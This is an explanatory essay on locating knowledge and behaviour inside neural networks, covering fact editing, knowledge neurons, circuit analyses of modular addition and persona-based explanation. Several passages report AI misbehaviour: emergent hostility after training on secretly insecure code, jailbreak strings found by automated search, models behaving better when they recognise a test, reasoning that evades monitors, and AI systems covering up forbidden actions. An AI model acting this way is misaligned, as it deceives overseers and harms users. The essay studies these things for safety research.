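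The map is less precise than it looks. To measure the effect of the neuron blocks, the experimenters restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. The noise also hides which building the sentence is about, as well as its city. A restored state might therefore carry only "this is the Eiffel Tower", which later layers use to find "Paris".

In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored states as before but held the neuron blocks at the subject's last token to their outputs from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers now helped little, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The middle blocks therefore seem to do something with the subject that the model needs for its answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks look up what the model has memorised about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.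 This is an explanation by organisation that gives each step a rough location.

### Moving the tower to Rome

The researchers tested the proposal by trying to rewrite single facts in a middle layer, using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one table of weights in a neuron block, W, as a memory that takes a key k and returns a value v, so that Wk = v. The key is a pattern of activations that identifies the fact's subject, and the value carries information about that subject.

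To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, an experimenter needs the tower's key and a new value. The key, k*, is the average pattern that the tower's name produces at the end of several short texts. The new value, v*, comes from a search for an output that makes the model answer "Rome" while changing its continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible. The new weights are

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

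C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. The formula makes uᵀk* equal to 1, so that the tower's key returns exactly v*, while keeping the disturbance to other keys small. Suppose the tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8). If u were (1, 0), the Louvre would receive 0.6 of the change meant for the tower. If u is (1, −0.75), the tower receives all of the change and the Louvre receives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

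Meng and colleagues tested the method on false statements to which the model initially gave a low probability. The table gives their results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The columns for the edited statement and its paraphrases show how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one after the edit. The last column shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris.

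| Method | Edited statement (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

No other method they tried carried edits over to paraphrases so well while barely affecting similar subjects. Each edit, however, worked in only one direction. A model that had learned a new landmark for Seattle needed a separate edit before it would name Seattle when given the landmark. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of an edited model placing the Eiffel Tower across from St Peter's Basilica, but warns that the edit is more finicky than readers might think.

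Edits generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak of the causal traces, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. But the procedure doesn't test whether the layer held "Paris" before the edit. The formula replaces the layer's original output for the tower, Wk*, with a value chosen to make the rest of the model output "Rome". It would work the same way if Wk* had nothing to do with Paris. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

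### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

Tracing and editing can both work best in the middle layers on average, even if the best layer for tracing a particular fact is not the best layer for editing it. Suppose causal tracing points to layer 5 for the Eiffel Tower's location and to layer 17 for the Colosseum's. If tracing shows where to edit, the Eiffel Tower's location should be easier to change by editing layer 5, and the Colosseum's by editing layer 17.

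Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made this comparison for 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used only statements from the same collection that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the neuron blocks, five layers at a time, and then edited it with ROME at nine different layers. The tracing score was the fraction of the lost probability that the restoration recovered. The edit score was the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.

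At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing methods aimed at layers 4 to 9 still worked on them.

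The 94.7 per cent is less informative than it sounds. ROME's average edit score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, and little was left for tracing to predict. This is less of a problem for the paraphrase results, where the choice of layer accounted for only 27.9 per cent of the variation and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

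Hase and colleagues looked for the relationship in many other ways. They used a second set of facts, a second model (GPT-2 XL), wider tracing windows and other measures of success, and they tried locating facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. When they looked only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added 0.2 points. They also changed the editing task, erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. The relationship was strongest in an artificial task that copied the conditions of causal tracing, in which they edited the model to give the right answer even when noise hid the subject. Tracing added 3.2 points in that task, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

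Hase and colleagues suggested an explanation for why an edit can work in a layer other than the ones storing the fact: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same running total, so an edit can override a fact without changing the layers that store it. Suppose three layers each add 1 to the score for "Paris". If an edit makes a fourth layer add 5 to the score for "Rome", the model will answer "Rome" even though the first three layers still add what they did before. Hase and colleagues found it puzzling that many layers could store the same fact, because swapping a model's layers usually damages it badly, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

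Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is useless. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They also warn that larger models might behave differently, but later work hasn't always used larger models. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL and a smaller set on Llama-2-7b. It applied ROME at a default layer without causal tracing. If Hase and colleagues are right, this is a sensible choice, and the success of an edit in such a study is no evidence of where the judgement was stored.

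### Truthfulness in random places

Editing could still be evidence of location if an edit worked in one place and failed elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case that seemed to meet this standard, though it concerned a model's tendency to answer truthfully rather than a single fact. Kenneth Li and colleagues had used probes to find the attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. When they shifted those activations toward true answers, the model became more truthful.

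Wang and Veitch repeated this with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They scored the answers for informativeness as well as truthfulness, because a model that declined every question would never say anything false. Pushing the 16 heads chosen by the probes worked much better than pushing 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would have taken this as good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

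But the direction of the push came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so the method may have suited those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a small adjustment on pairs of true and false answers and let it act only through the heads being tested. Adjusting the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but adjusting 16 random heads often worked just as well.

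They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own. None of the five had scored well with a probe. If 5 in 24 is typical, about 210 of the model's heads would each be enough, although with such a small sample the true number could be under 100 or over 400. Someone monitoring the model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would miss a change made through any of the others.

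Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit, by itself, provides little or no evidence of location. This seems right, because a trained edit can supply the behaviour itself if it has a route to the model's output. The complicated maps that Sutter and colleagues studied have a similar problem. The probes may still have found something, since the chosen heads kept a slight advantage when the model rated fixed answers instead of writing its own. Those heads may carry information about truth that has little influence on what the model writes.

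### Neurons for facts and for grammar

Damai Dai and colleagues (2022) had made the bolder claim that individual "knowledge neurons" express particular facts. They studied BERT, an earlier Google model that fills in missing words. For a given fact, they raised each neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the steps affected the probability of the right answer. They repeated this for several wordings of the fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of them, typically a handful. Silencing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by about 30 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by a similar amount.

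Changing the probability of an answer is easier than changing the answer. As the table above shows, GPT-2 XL ranked the false answer above the true one in 28.7 per cent of cases after edits to its knowledge neurons, compared with 22.2 per cent without an edit. The method was designed for BERT, not GPT-2 XL. But Jingcheng Niu and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in BERT as well as in GPT-2 and Llama 2, and found that interventions usually shifted probabilities without changing which answer came first.

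Niu and colleagues also found that the same procedure picks out neurons for grammar, such as those that help the model choose between "this" and "these". It would be odd to say that a neuron stores the fact that "books" takes "these" the way a filing cabinet stores a document. They argued that the neurons hold patterns of word use, which needn't amount to knowledge. One could reply that knowledge of grammar is knowledge too, but the procedure still can't distinguish a neuron that stores a fact from one that helps produce the right word for some other reason.

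For many facts, the neurons identified also depend on how the question is worded (Yuheng Chen and colleagues, 2025). For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The city where you can find the Eiffel Tower is" may lead to separate sets of neurons. Keeping only the neurons that the wordings share, as Dai and colleagues did, hides this variation. Chen and colleagues proposed that a location often corresponds to a fact combined with a way of asking for it. They found that edits were more robust when they took this into account, so the variation isn't just measurement noise.

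### The Hydra effect

Removing a part tests more directly whether a model needs it, but the rest of the model may compensate for the loss. Tom McGrath and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model as it recalled facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often did more to promote the right answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some of the last neuron blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also compensated by lowering it less.

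Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the score for "Paris", a later attention layer adds 1, and a late neuron block subtracts 2, for a total of 3. When an experimenter ablates the layer that adds 4, the later layer adds 2.5 and the neuron block subtracts only 1, so the total is 1.5. The score has fallen by only 1.5, although the ablated layer contributed 4 in the intact model. A layer's contribution can therefore differ from how much the result depends on it.

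This differs from having two copies of a signal, because the later layer did less before the ablation. The effect appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with damage. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) later found similar compensation in several families of models, though it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Experimenters can therefore learn more from an ablation if they also measure how the remaining parts change.

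### How "Paris" wins

Mor Geva and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J get from the subject to the answer, partly by blocking attention between chosen tokens. They found that neuron blocks in the early and middle layers add many properties of the subject at its last token. For the Eiffel Tower, these might include Paris, iron and tourism. Information about the question, such as that the answer should be a city, moves to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then extract the property that fits.

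Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2024) found that even this last part involves several mechanisms whose effects add up. Some heads mostly promote things associated with the subject, while others mostly promote answers of the right type, whatever the subject is. A made-up example shows why the combination matters:

| Possible answer | From the subject | From the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
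| iron | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| London | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Neither set of heads gives "Paris" its highest score, but "Paris" has the highest total. No single part makes "Paris" the top answer, although every score in the table comes from a part with a known location. The table also lets us predict that the model would output "iron" if someone silenced the heads that respond to the question, because the remaining scores would depend on the tower but not on what was asked about it. A causal trace that showed only where "Paris" can be restored would not support that prediction.

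Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) also concluded that factual recall is redundant and distributed, and that the layers involved need not be next to each other. But facts may be easier to locate in some newer architectures. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn compared languages in which mixture-of-experts models could recall a fact with languages in which they couldn't. They identified a small number of experts, which are blocks that the models activate selectively. Removing these experts made the models worse at recalling the facts.

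Knowing the steps can also improve edits. Phillip Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to remove or change facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, in models including Google's Gemma. They compared edits to the neuron blocks that look up facts with edits to whichever parts had the largest measured effect on the output. Edits to the lookup blocks held up better when the experimenters asked for the fact in a different format. These edits also did less damage to the models' other abilities, and the models were slower to relearn the original fact.

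This is the best evidence that location matters for editing, and it is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who mostly measured whether the model gave a new answer. An edit can produce a new answer by overriding the old fact. Guo and colleagues measured whether the old fact was still available by another route. If an edit affects only the heads that extract an athlete's sport at the end of a sentence, the model may still retrieve the sport through different heads when asked a multiple-choice question. An edit to the lookup step interferes with all the routes that depend on it. Guo and colleagues could choose that step only because earlier studies had worked out what the model's parts do.

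Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning, in which researchers try to make a model lose specific knowledge, in experiments where they knew which weights held that knowledge. Changing only those weights did not reliably improve the balance between removing the target knowledge and keeping everything else.

### Training models to be local

Developers can decide before training where a model will store certain knowledge, rather than search for it afterwards. Igor Shilov and colleagues (2025) reserved some of a model's weights for one subject and arranged the training so that passages labelled as belonging to that subject changed only those weights. They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, by setting the reserved weights to zero after training. Training the knowledge back in took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard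 unlearning method. When some passages were mislabelled, the method also worked better than leaving biology out of the training data, apparently because knowledge from unlabelled biology passages tended to end up in the reserved weights too.

The developer has to choose the subject and label the text before training begins, and deleting the weights reduces the finished model's capacity. The developer then knows which weights store the biology, but not how the model uses them to answer a question about cells, just as a chemist who has extracted morphine from opium knows which substance relieves pain but not how it does so.

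Leo Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models whose organisation is easier to follow. They forced most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the most extreme cases, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits they recovered were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, another registered whether they were single or double, and an attention head copied that information to the end. This circuit explains the behaviour because it includes the connections as well as the neurons. Such models took between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. The team had also not managed to keep them interpretable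 beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, would build locality into the hardware. Ordinary AI chips exchange huge amounts of data, which makes densely connected networks practical. Seet and colleagues suggest machines that exchange less data but do more at each node, in the hope that designers would then have to use models with fewer tangled interactions. Their argument is an analogy with simple statistical models such as

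y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here each input x contributes separately to the result y, so we can tell what it does without looking at the others. This is close to what Wimsatt calls aggregativity. Aggregativity fails when inputs matter in combination, and ten inputs have 1,013 combinations of two or more. Language depends heavily on combinations, such as "not bad", so a language model can't avoid them all.

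The evidence for the proposal is still limited. Seet and colleagues cite a method that penalises long connections during training and makes networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but researchers have tried it only on small tasks. They also use the brain as a precedent for local hardware, and accept that nobody can interpret a brain as they would a simple statistical model. They attribute this to a mismatch between the functions nerve cells compute and those people use in mathematics. If they are right about the brain, doing more at each node could make the connections easier to follow but the nodes harder to understand.

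## Can a model's behaviour be explained without a part for each state?

Researchers can explain some of a model's behaviour without finding a separate part for each of its states. Their clearest success so far is with a small network whose parts they also know well, so they can see how much of the explanation comes from the parts and how much from how the parts are organised.

### Adding on a circle

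In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network, of the same general type as a language model, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to do the rest.

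It does this by placing the numbers round a circle. The number a goes at the angle 2πka/p, where 2π is a full turn, p is 113 and k is a whole number that determines the order of the numbers round the circle. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and adds two angles with the help of identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is approximately a weighted sum of waves, one for each of a handful of values of k:

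cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. If c is wrong, a + b − c is not a multiple of p. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, k(a + b − c) isn't a multiple of p either, so every cosine is less than 1. The right answer therefore has the highest total.

Take p = 7 and the sum 5 + 4, which leaves a remainder of 2. With two waves of equal weight, the scores are:

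| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Either wave alone would pick the right answer, but by a smaller margin. When p is 113, a single wave gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so even a slight error could make the wrong answer win. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. The margin is larger because a wrong answer that scores high on one wave usually scores much lower on another.

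Each wave can be located in the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single value of k, and the neurons for one wave affected the scores almost entirely through that wave. Removing ten directions from the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each wave, made the network do worse than random guessing, while keeping only those ten made it do slightly better than the unaltered network.

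The state of having reached a particular answer is harder to locate. Before the network computes its final scores, that state consists of the positions of all five waves together, and the same neurons carry those positions whatever the answer is. Someone who knew which neurons belonged to which wave, but not how the waves combine, could not explain why the network adds correctly.

The explanation also revealed a change that could not be seen in the network's answers. The network soon got all its training sums right, but it failed on new sums until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, and then improved suddenly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage with only the five waves and without them. They found that it came to rely on the waves between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data,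 while it still did poorly on new sums. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the answers it had memorised.

This took a lot of manual work on a tiny network trained on one task. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would happen.

### Clocks and pizzas

A second network can give the same answers by a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. One could vary its attention with the input, and it used roughly the method just described, which they call the Clock. The other had fixed attention, which made it harder to multiply one input by another. It learned what they call the Pizza, because the method uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge.

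The Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The point halfway between them lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. Doubling that gives 30°, which is one o'clock, the right answer. For some other pairs with the same sum, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195°, but doubling that gives 390°, which is also 30°.

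The method works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza's score for an answer includes an extra factor that measures how far the midpoint is from the centre:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. The main circles have k equal to 17, 3 and 44. If a and b differ by 26, the extra factor is only 0.03 on the first circle, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third.

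Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by removing circles. With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its mistakes depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4 per cent right and the Clock network got them all right. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula accounted for 75 per cent.

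Correct answers alone therefore don't show how a network is organised, but its confidence in them can. The intact Pizza network gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, and the Clock network doesn't, so an observer who also saw the scores could tell the two apart without removing anything. Timing similarly distinguished Cummins's calculators.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel and others that didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract procedure underlies this apparent variety. That is compatible with the differences Zhong and colleagues measured, because two networks can share a procedure at one level of description and differ at a finer one. Predicting what happens when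 someone removes a circle requires the finer description.

### The queen that comes out early

Researchers could find the waves in the addition network. In 1977, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program with a tendency that corresponded to no such part. The designer of a rival program had complained that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents who believed it could expect to chase the queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program, at any level, amounted to a statement that it should get its queen out early.

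A chess program could bring its queen out early without having a rule about queens. Suppose it adds 0.1 to its rating of a position for every square that one of its pieces can move to. After both players have moved their king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares. From h5 it could reach 13, so moving it there adds 0.9 to the rating. Moving a knight from g1 to f3 increases that knight's options from 3 to 5, which adds only 0.2. The program will therefore bring the queen out unless it searches far enough ahead to include Black's repeated attacks on the queen. The bonus applies to every piece, and the programmer may never have thought about queens.

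Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew on another of Dennett's essays in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), which presents his own view, not his team's. He distinguishes two versions of the idea that networks represent features as directions. In the weak version, many of the features a network uses are directions, and he thinks the evidence supports this. In the strong version, all or nearly all of them are. If the strong version were true and every direction had one meaning that people could understand, a long enough list of features would describe the whole network, and someone could check the network for safety by going through the list. Smith doubts both the strong version and the assumption that every direction has one such meaning.

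His doubt about meaning starts from ordinary programs. A loop often has a counter that records how many times it has run. The counter is a definite internal state, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and nobody could work out its purpose without understanding the loop. Researchers who judge a feature by the texts that activate it would probably dismiss such a counter as meaningless. Even a feature with a clear label may explain little. If we know only that a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature, we don't know whether it just checks for Arabic letters or also responds to grammar.

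Smith's doubt about the strong version concerns what he, following Dennett, calls tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet might stand for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves appropriately without such a part. A chess program could store the rule that knights move in an L shape, but something would then have to apply the rule. If that also required a stored rule, the regress would never end. At some point the system must act correctly without consulting a stored rule. Smith suggests a network might handle knights entirely in this way, through a collection of circuits and rough rules.

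His main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Some judgements about a position can be read from the network. But if AlphaZero prefers move A to move B because a long search found better positions on average after A, there may be nothing smaller than the whole system that represents its reasons. Suppose the search rates 1,000 positions after each move from 0 to 1, and the averages are 0.55 for A and 0.52 for B. Changing one rating shifts an average by at most 0.001, so at least 30 ratings would have to change for the averages to be equal.

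An obvious reply is that a tacit tendency must still have a causal basis, which researchers can trace. This is correct but limited. In the imagined chess program, they could delete the line of code that adds the bonus and check that the queen no longer comes out early. In AlphaZero, they could record every rating in the search. Smith grants in a footnote that the decision to play A is presumably explicit somewhere, even if the reasons for it are not. He doesn't deny the realisation claim, that every state consists in something in the system.

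Tracing the causes still doesn't reveal a separate part for the habit, however. The bonus makes the difference to whether the queen comes out early, but it also affects how the program plays its rooks and bishops, and with different pieces on the board it would lead to different habits. An explanation of why the queen comes out has to combine the bonus with facts about how queens move and how far ahead the program searches. This is an explanation by organisation, although it mentions a located part. A researcher who searched the program for a feature meaning "queen out early" would find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the habit had no explanation.

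AlphaZero shows that tacit representation is possible, but not that language models rely on it much. Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. Researchers may also fail to find an explicit representation because they are using the wrong coordinates. For example, networks that learned to multiply with remainders seemed to use every possible frequency, whereas those that learned addition used only a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this apparent complexity came from analysing a multiplication network in coordinates suited to addition, and that only a few frequencies matter once the coordinates suit multiplication.

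The network uses the same method as logarithms, turning multiplication into addition, and then adds on a circle. With remainders after division by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2, 3³ leaves 6 and 3⁵ leaves 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5, and 3⁵ leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. The state had a simple location all along, but the researchers who used the other coordinates could not see it.

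### A subspace with a job

Explanations that use the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described in July 2026, appeal to both location and organisation. The J-space is a subspace of a language model's activations, so it has a location, but its claimed importance comes from its role in making information widely available to the rest of the model.

The researchers found it with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system would change if each input changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in texts (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The average gives one linear map for each layer, which researchers use to read the concepts the model represents there. If someone asks a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a good lens might show "spider" in the middle layers, even if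 the model only writes "eight".

Suppose a layer has two neurons. At one position in a text, raising the first neuron by 1 would raise the score for "spider" by 1, and raising the second by 1 would raise it by 0.2. At another position, the effects are 0.8 and −0.2. The averages are 0.9 and 0, so the lens reads "spider" from the first neuron alone. The second neuron does affect the score, but its effects depend on the context and cancel out in the average. The lens therefore locates directions by their role, meaning the effects they tend to have on the model's output across many contexts.

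A noisy position can distort the average. If the effects at a third position were −6 and 3, the average for the first neuron would fall from 0.9 to −1.4, reversing the lens's reading of the concept. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that such noise is a problem in practice. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. The boundaries of the subspace therefore depend somewhat on which version of the lens is used.

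Being able to read a representation is not enough to establish that it is widely available within the model. A paper published in April on the Transformer Circuits Thread found that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence what the model writes, but a state can have such effects through one narrow channel. If the J-space works like a noticeboard, replacing "spider" with "ant" there should change the model's answer about the number of legs from eight to six. The same replacement should also change its answers to questions about wings or the animal's name in French. If only the answer about legs changed, that would be evidence of a route to one answer, but not of a noticeboard.

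There is also a risk of circularity. The lens selects directions because they affect the model's output in many contexts, so we would expect changing them to affect the output. A fair test would compare them with other directions that have an equally large effect in one task, and check which also affect the output in tasks of a different kind. If the selected directions had broader effects, that would be evidence for a role that the selection method hadn't guaranteed.

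### Explaining a model by its character

All the explanations so far required looking inside the model. Other researchers think much of a model's behaviour is better explained at a higher level, as in the population view of the brain, or without any reference to the model's parts. For example, the gas law explains why the pressure in a sealed bottle rises in the sun without tracking individual molecules. The law works very well at ordinary pressures, but it can be badly wrong at several hundred times atmospheric pressure because it leaves out the space molecules take up and the attraction between them.

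Ari Holtzman, Peter West and Luke Zettlemoyer argued in 2023 that researchers should study language models as complex systems, and begin by sorting their behaviour into categories that explain how well they do across many tasks. They saw this partly as a way to show people who study mechanisms which behaviours to explain. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were much more sceptical of mechanistic work, arguing in 2025 that years of mechanistic interpretability had produced little insight, and that it is probably hopeless to compress a huge network into an account of parts that a person can follow. They preferred to start with large-scale properties of the whole system and work down to its parts only as far as necessary.

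Anthropic's persona selection model is the more specific proposal that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters by learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one character, the assistant. If this is right, we can often predict what the assistant will do by asking what a person with that character would do. The idea also has a practical use, since Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes work on an ideal persona for the company's assistant.

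In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class. The assistant's character can explain this difference, though the content of the code can't, since it was equally insecure in both cases. An assistant that secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious, which can't be inferred from helping a teacher.

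This explanation meets Weiskopf's standard without referring to any part of the model, because we can use it to say what would have happened in other conditions. It later helped researchers find such a part. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such training, and found a feature connected with toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made the altered model behave better, which supported the explanation by character.

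The main objection is that a higher-level explanation may fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the gas law does at high pressure. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) found strings of apparently meaningless characters that made chat models comply with harmful requests when added to them. No account of the assistant's character would lead us to expect this, because meaningless text doesn't weaken a person's scruples. A defender could say that the string makes the model drop the assistant persona, but that redescribes the failure without predicting which strings will cause it. Similarly, "it adds" is a true and useful description of both addition networks until someone removes most of the circles. After that, only an account of the networks' internals predicts which sums will fail.

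The objection is a good reason to distrust explanations by character in conditions that raise safety concerns, such as deliberate attacks or tasks unlike anything in training. But an explanation of the parts would not necessarily do better. Zou and colleagues needed access to a model's internals to find their strings, but they found them by automated search, not by understanding any mechanism. A partial account of a model's circuits can also fail on unusual inputs, because other circuits may take over.

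### Two teams change their priorities

In the early 2020s, the most ambitious interpretability researchers hoped to break a whole model into parts and understand it completely. Two leading teams have since moved away from that goal, for somewhat different reasons.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which described their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. They now measure progress on proxy tasks, which are test problems chosen to resemble the real ones. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and designing something more complicated only if those fail. They still support curiosity-driven research, provided that researchers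 limit the time they spend on it and eventually check the results on a proxy task.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk, draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the test misleading. Steering, a simple method in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations, countered this effect better than complex methods did. Nanda had been pessimistic about the field's larger goal for some time. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

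Some of the interest in explaining a model's behaviour without finding a part for each state came from disappointing results in mapping features. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that seemed to mean "God" but might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Lie detectors based on such maps generally did no better than simpler ones.

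Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in priorities on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more attention to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

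Lindsey stresses that safety researchers badly need interpretability now. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who can read only what a model writes may therefore miss more, which is a reason to monitor its activations. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To learn why, investigators often have to find out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

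Both teams have set aside a complete list of parts as a main goal, but they still need to locate some states, because steering requires a direction to add and monitoring requires knowing which activations to watch. Nanda in effect concedes that such a list is probably unattainable, at least by any method he can see. Lindsey mainly argues that other work is more urgent, which does not imply that the team has decided the project will fail. Anthropic's interest in several levels of abstraction does suggest, however, that its researchers no longer expect a description of components to answer every question.

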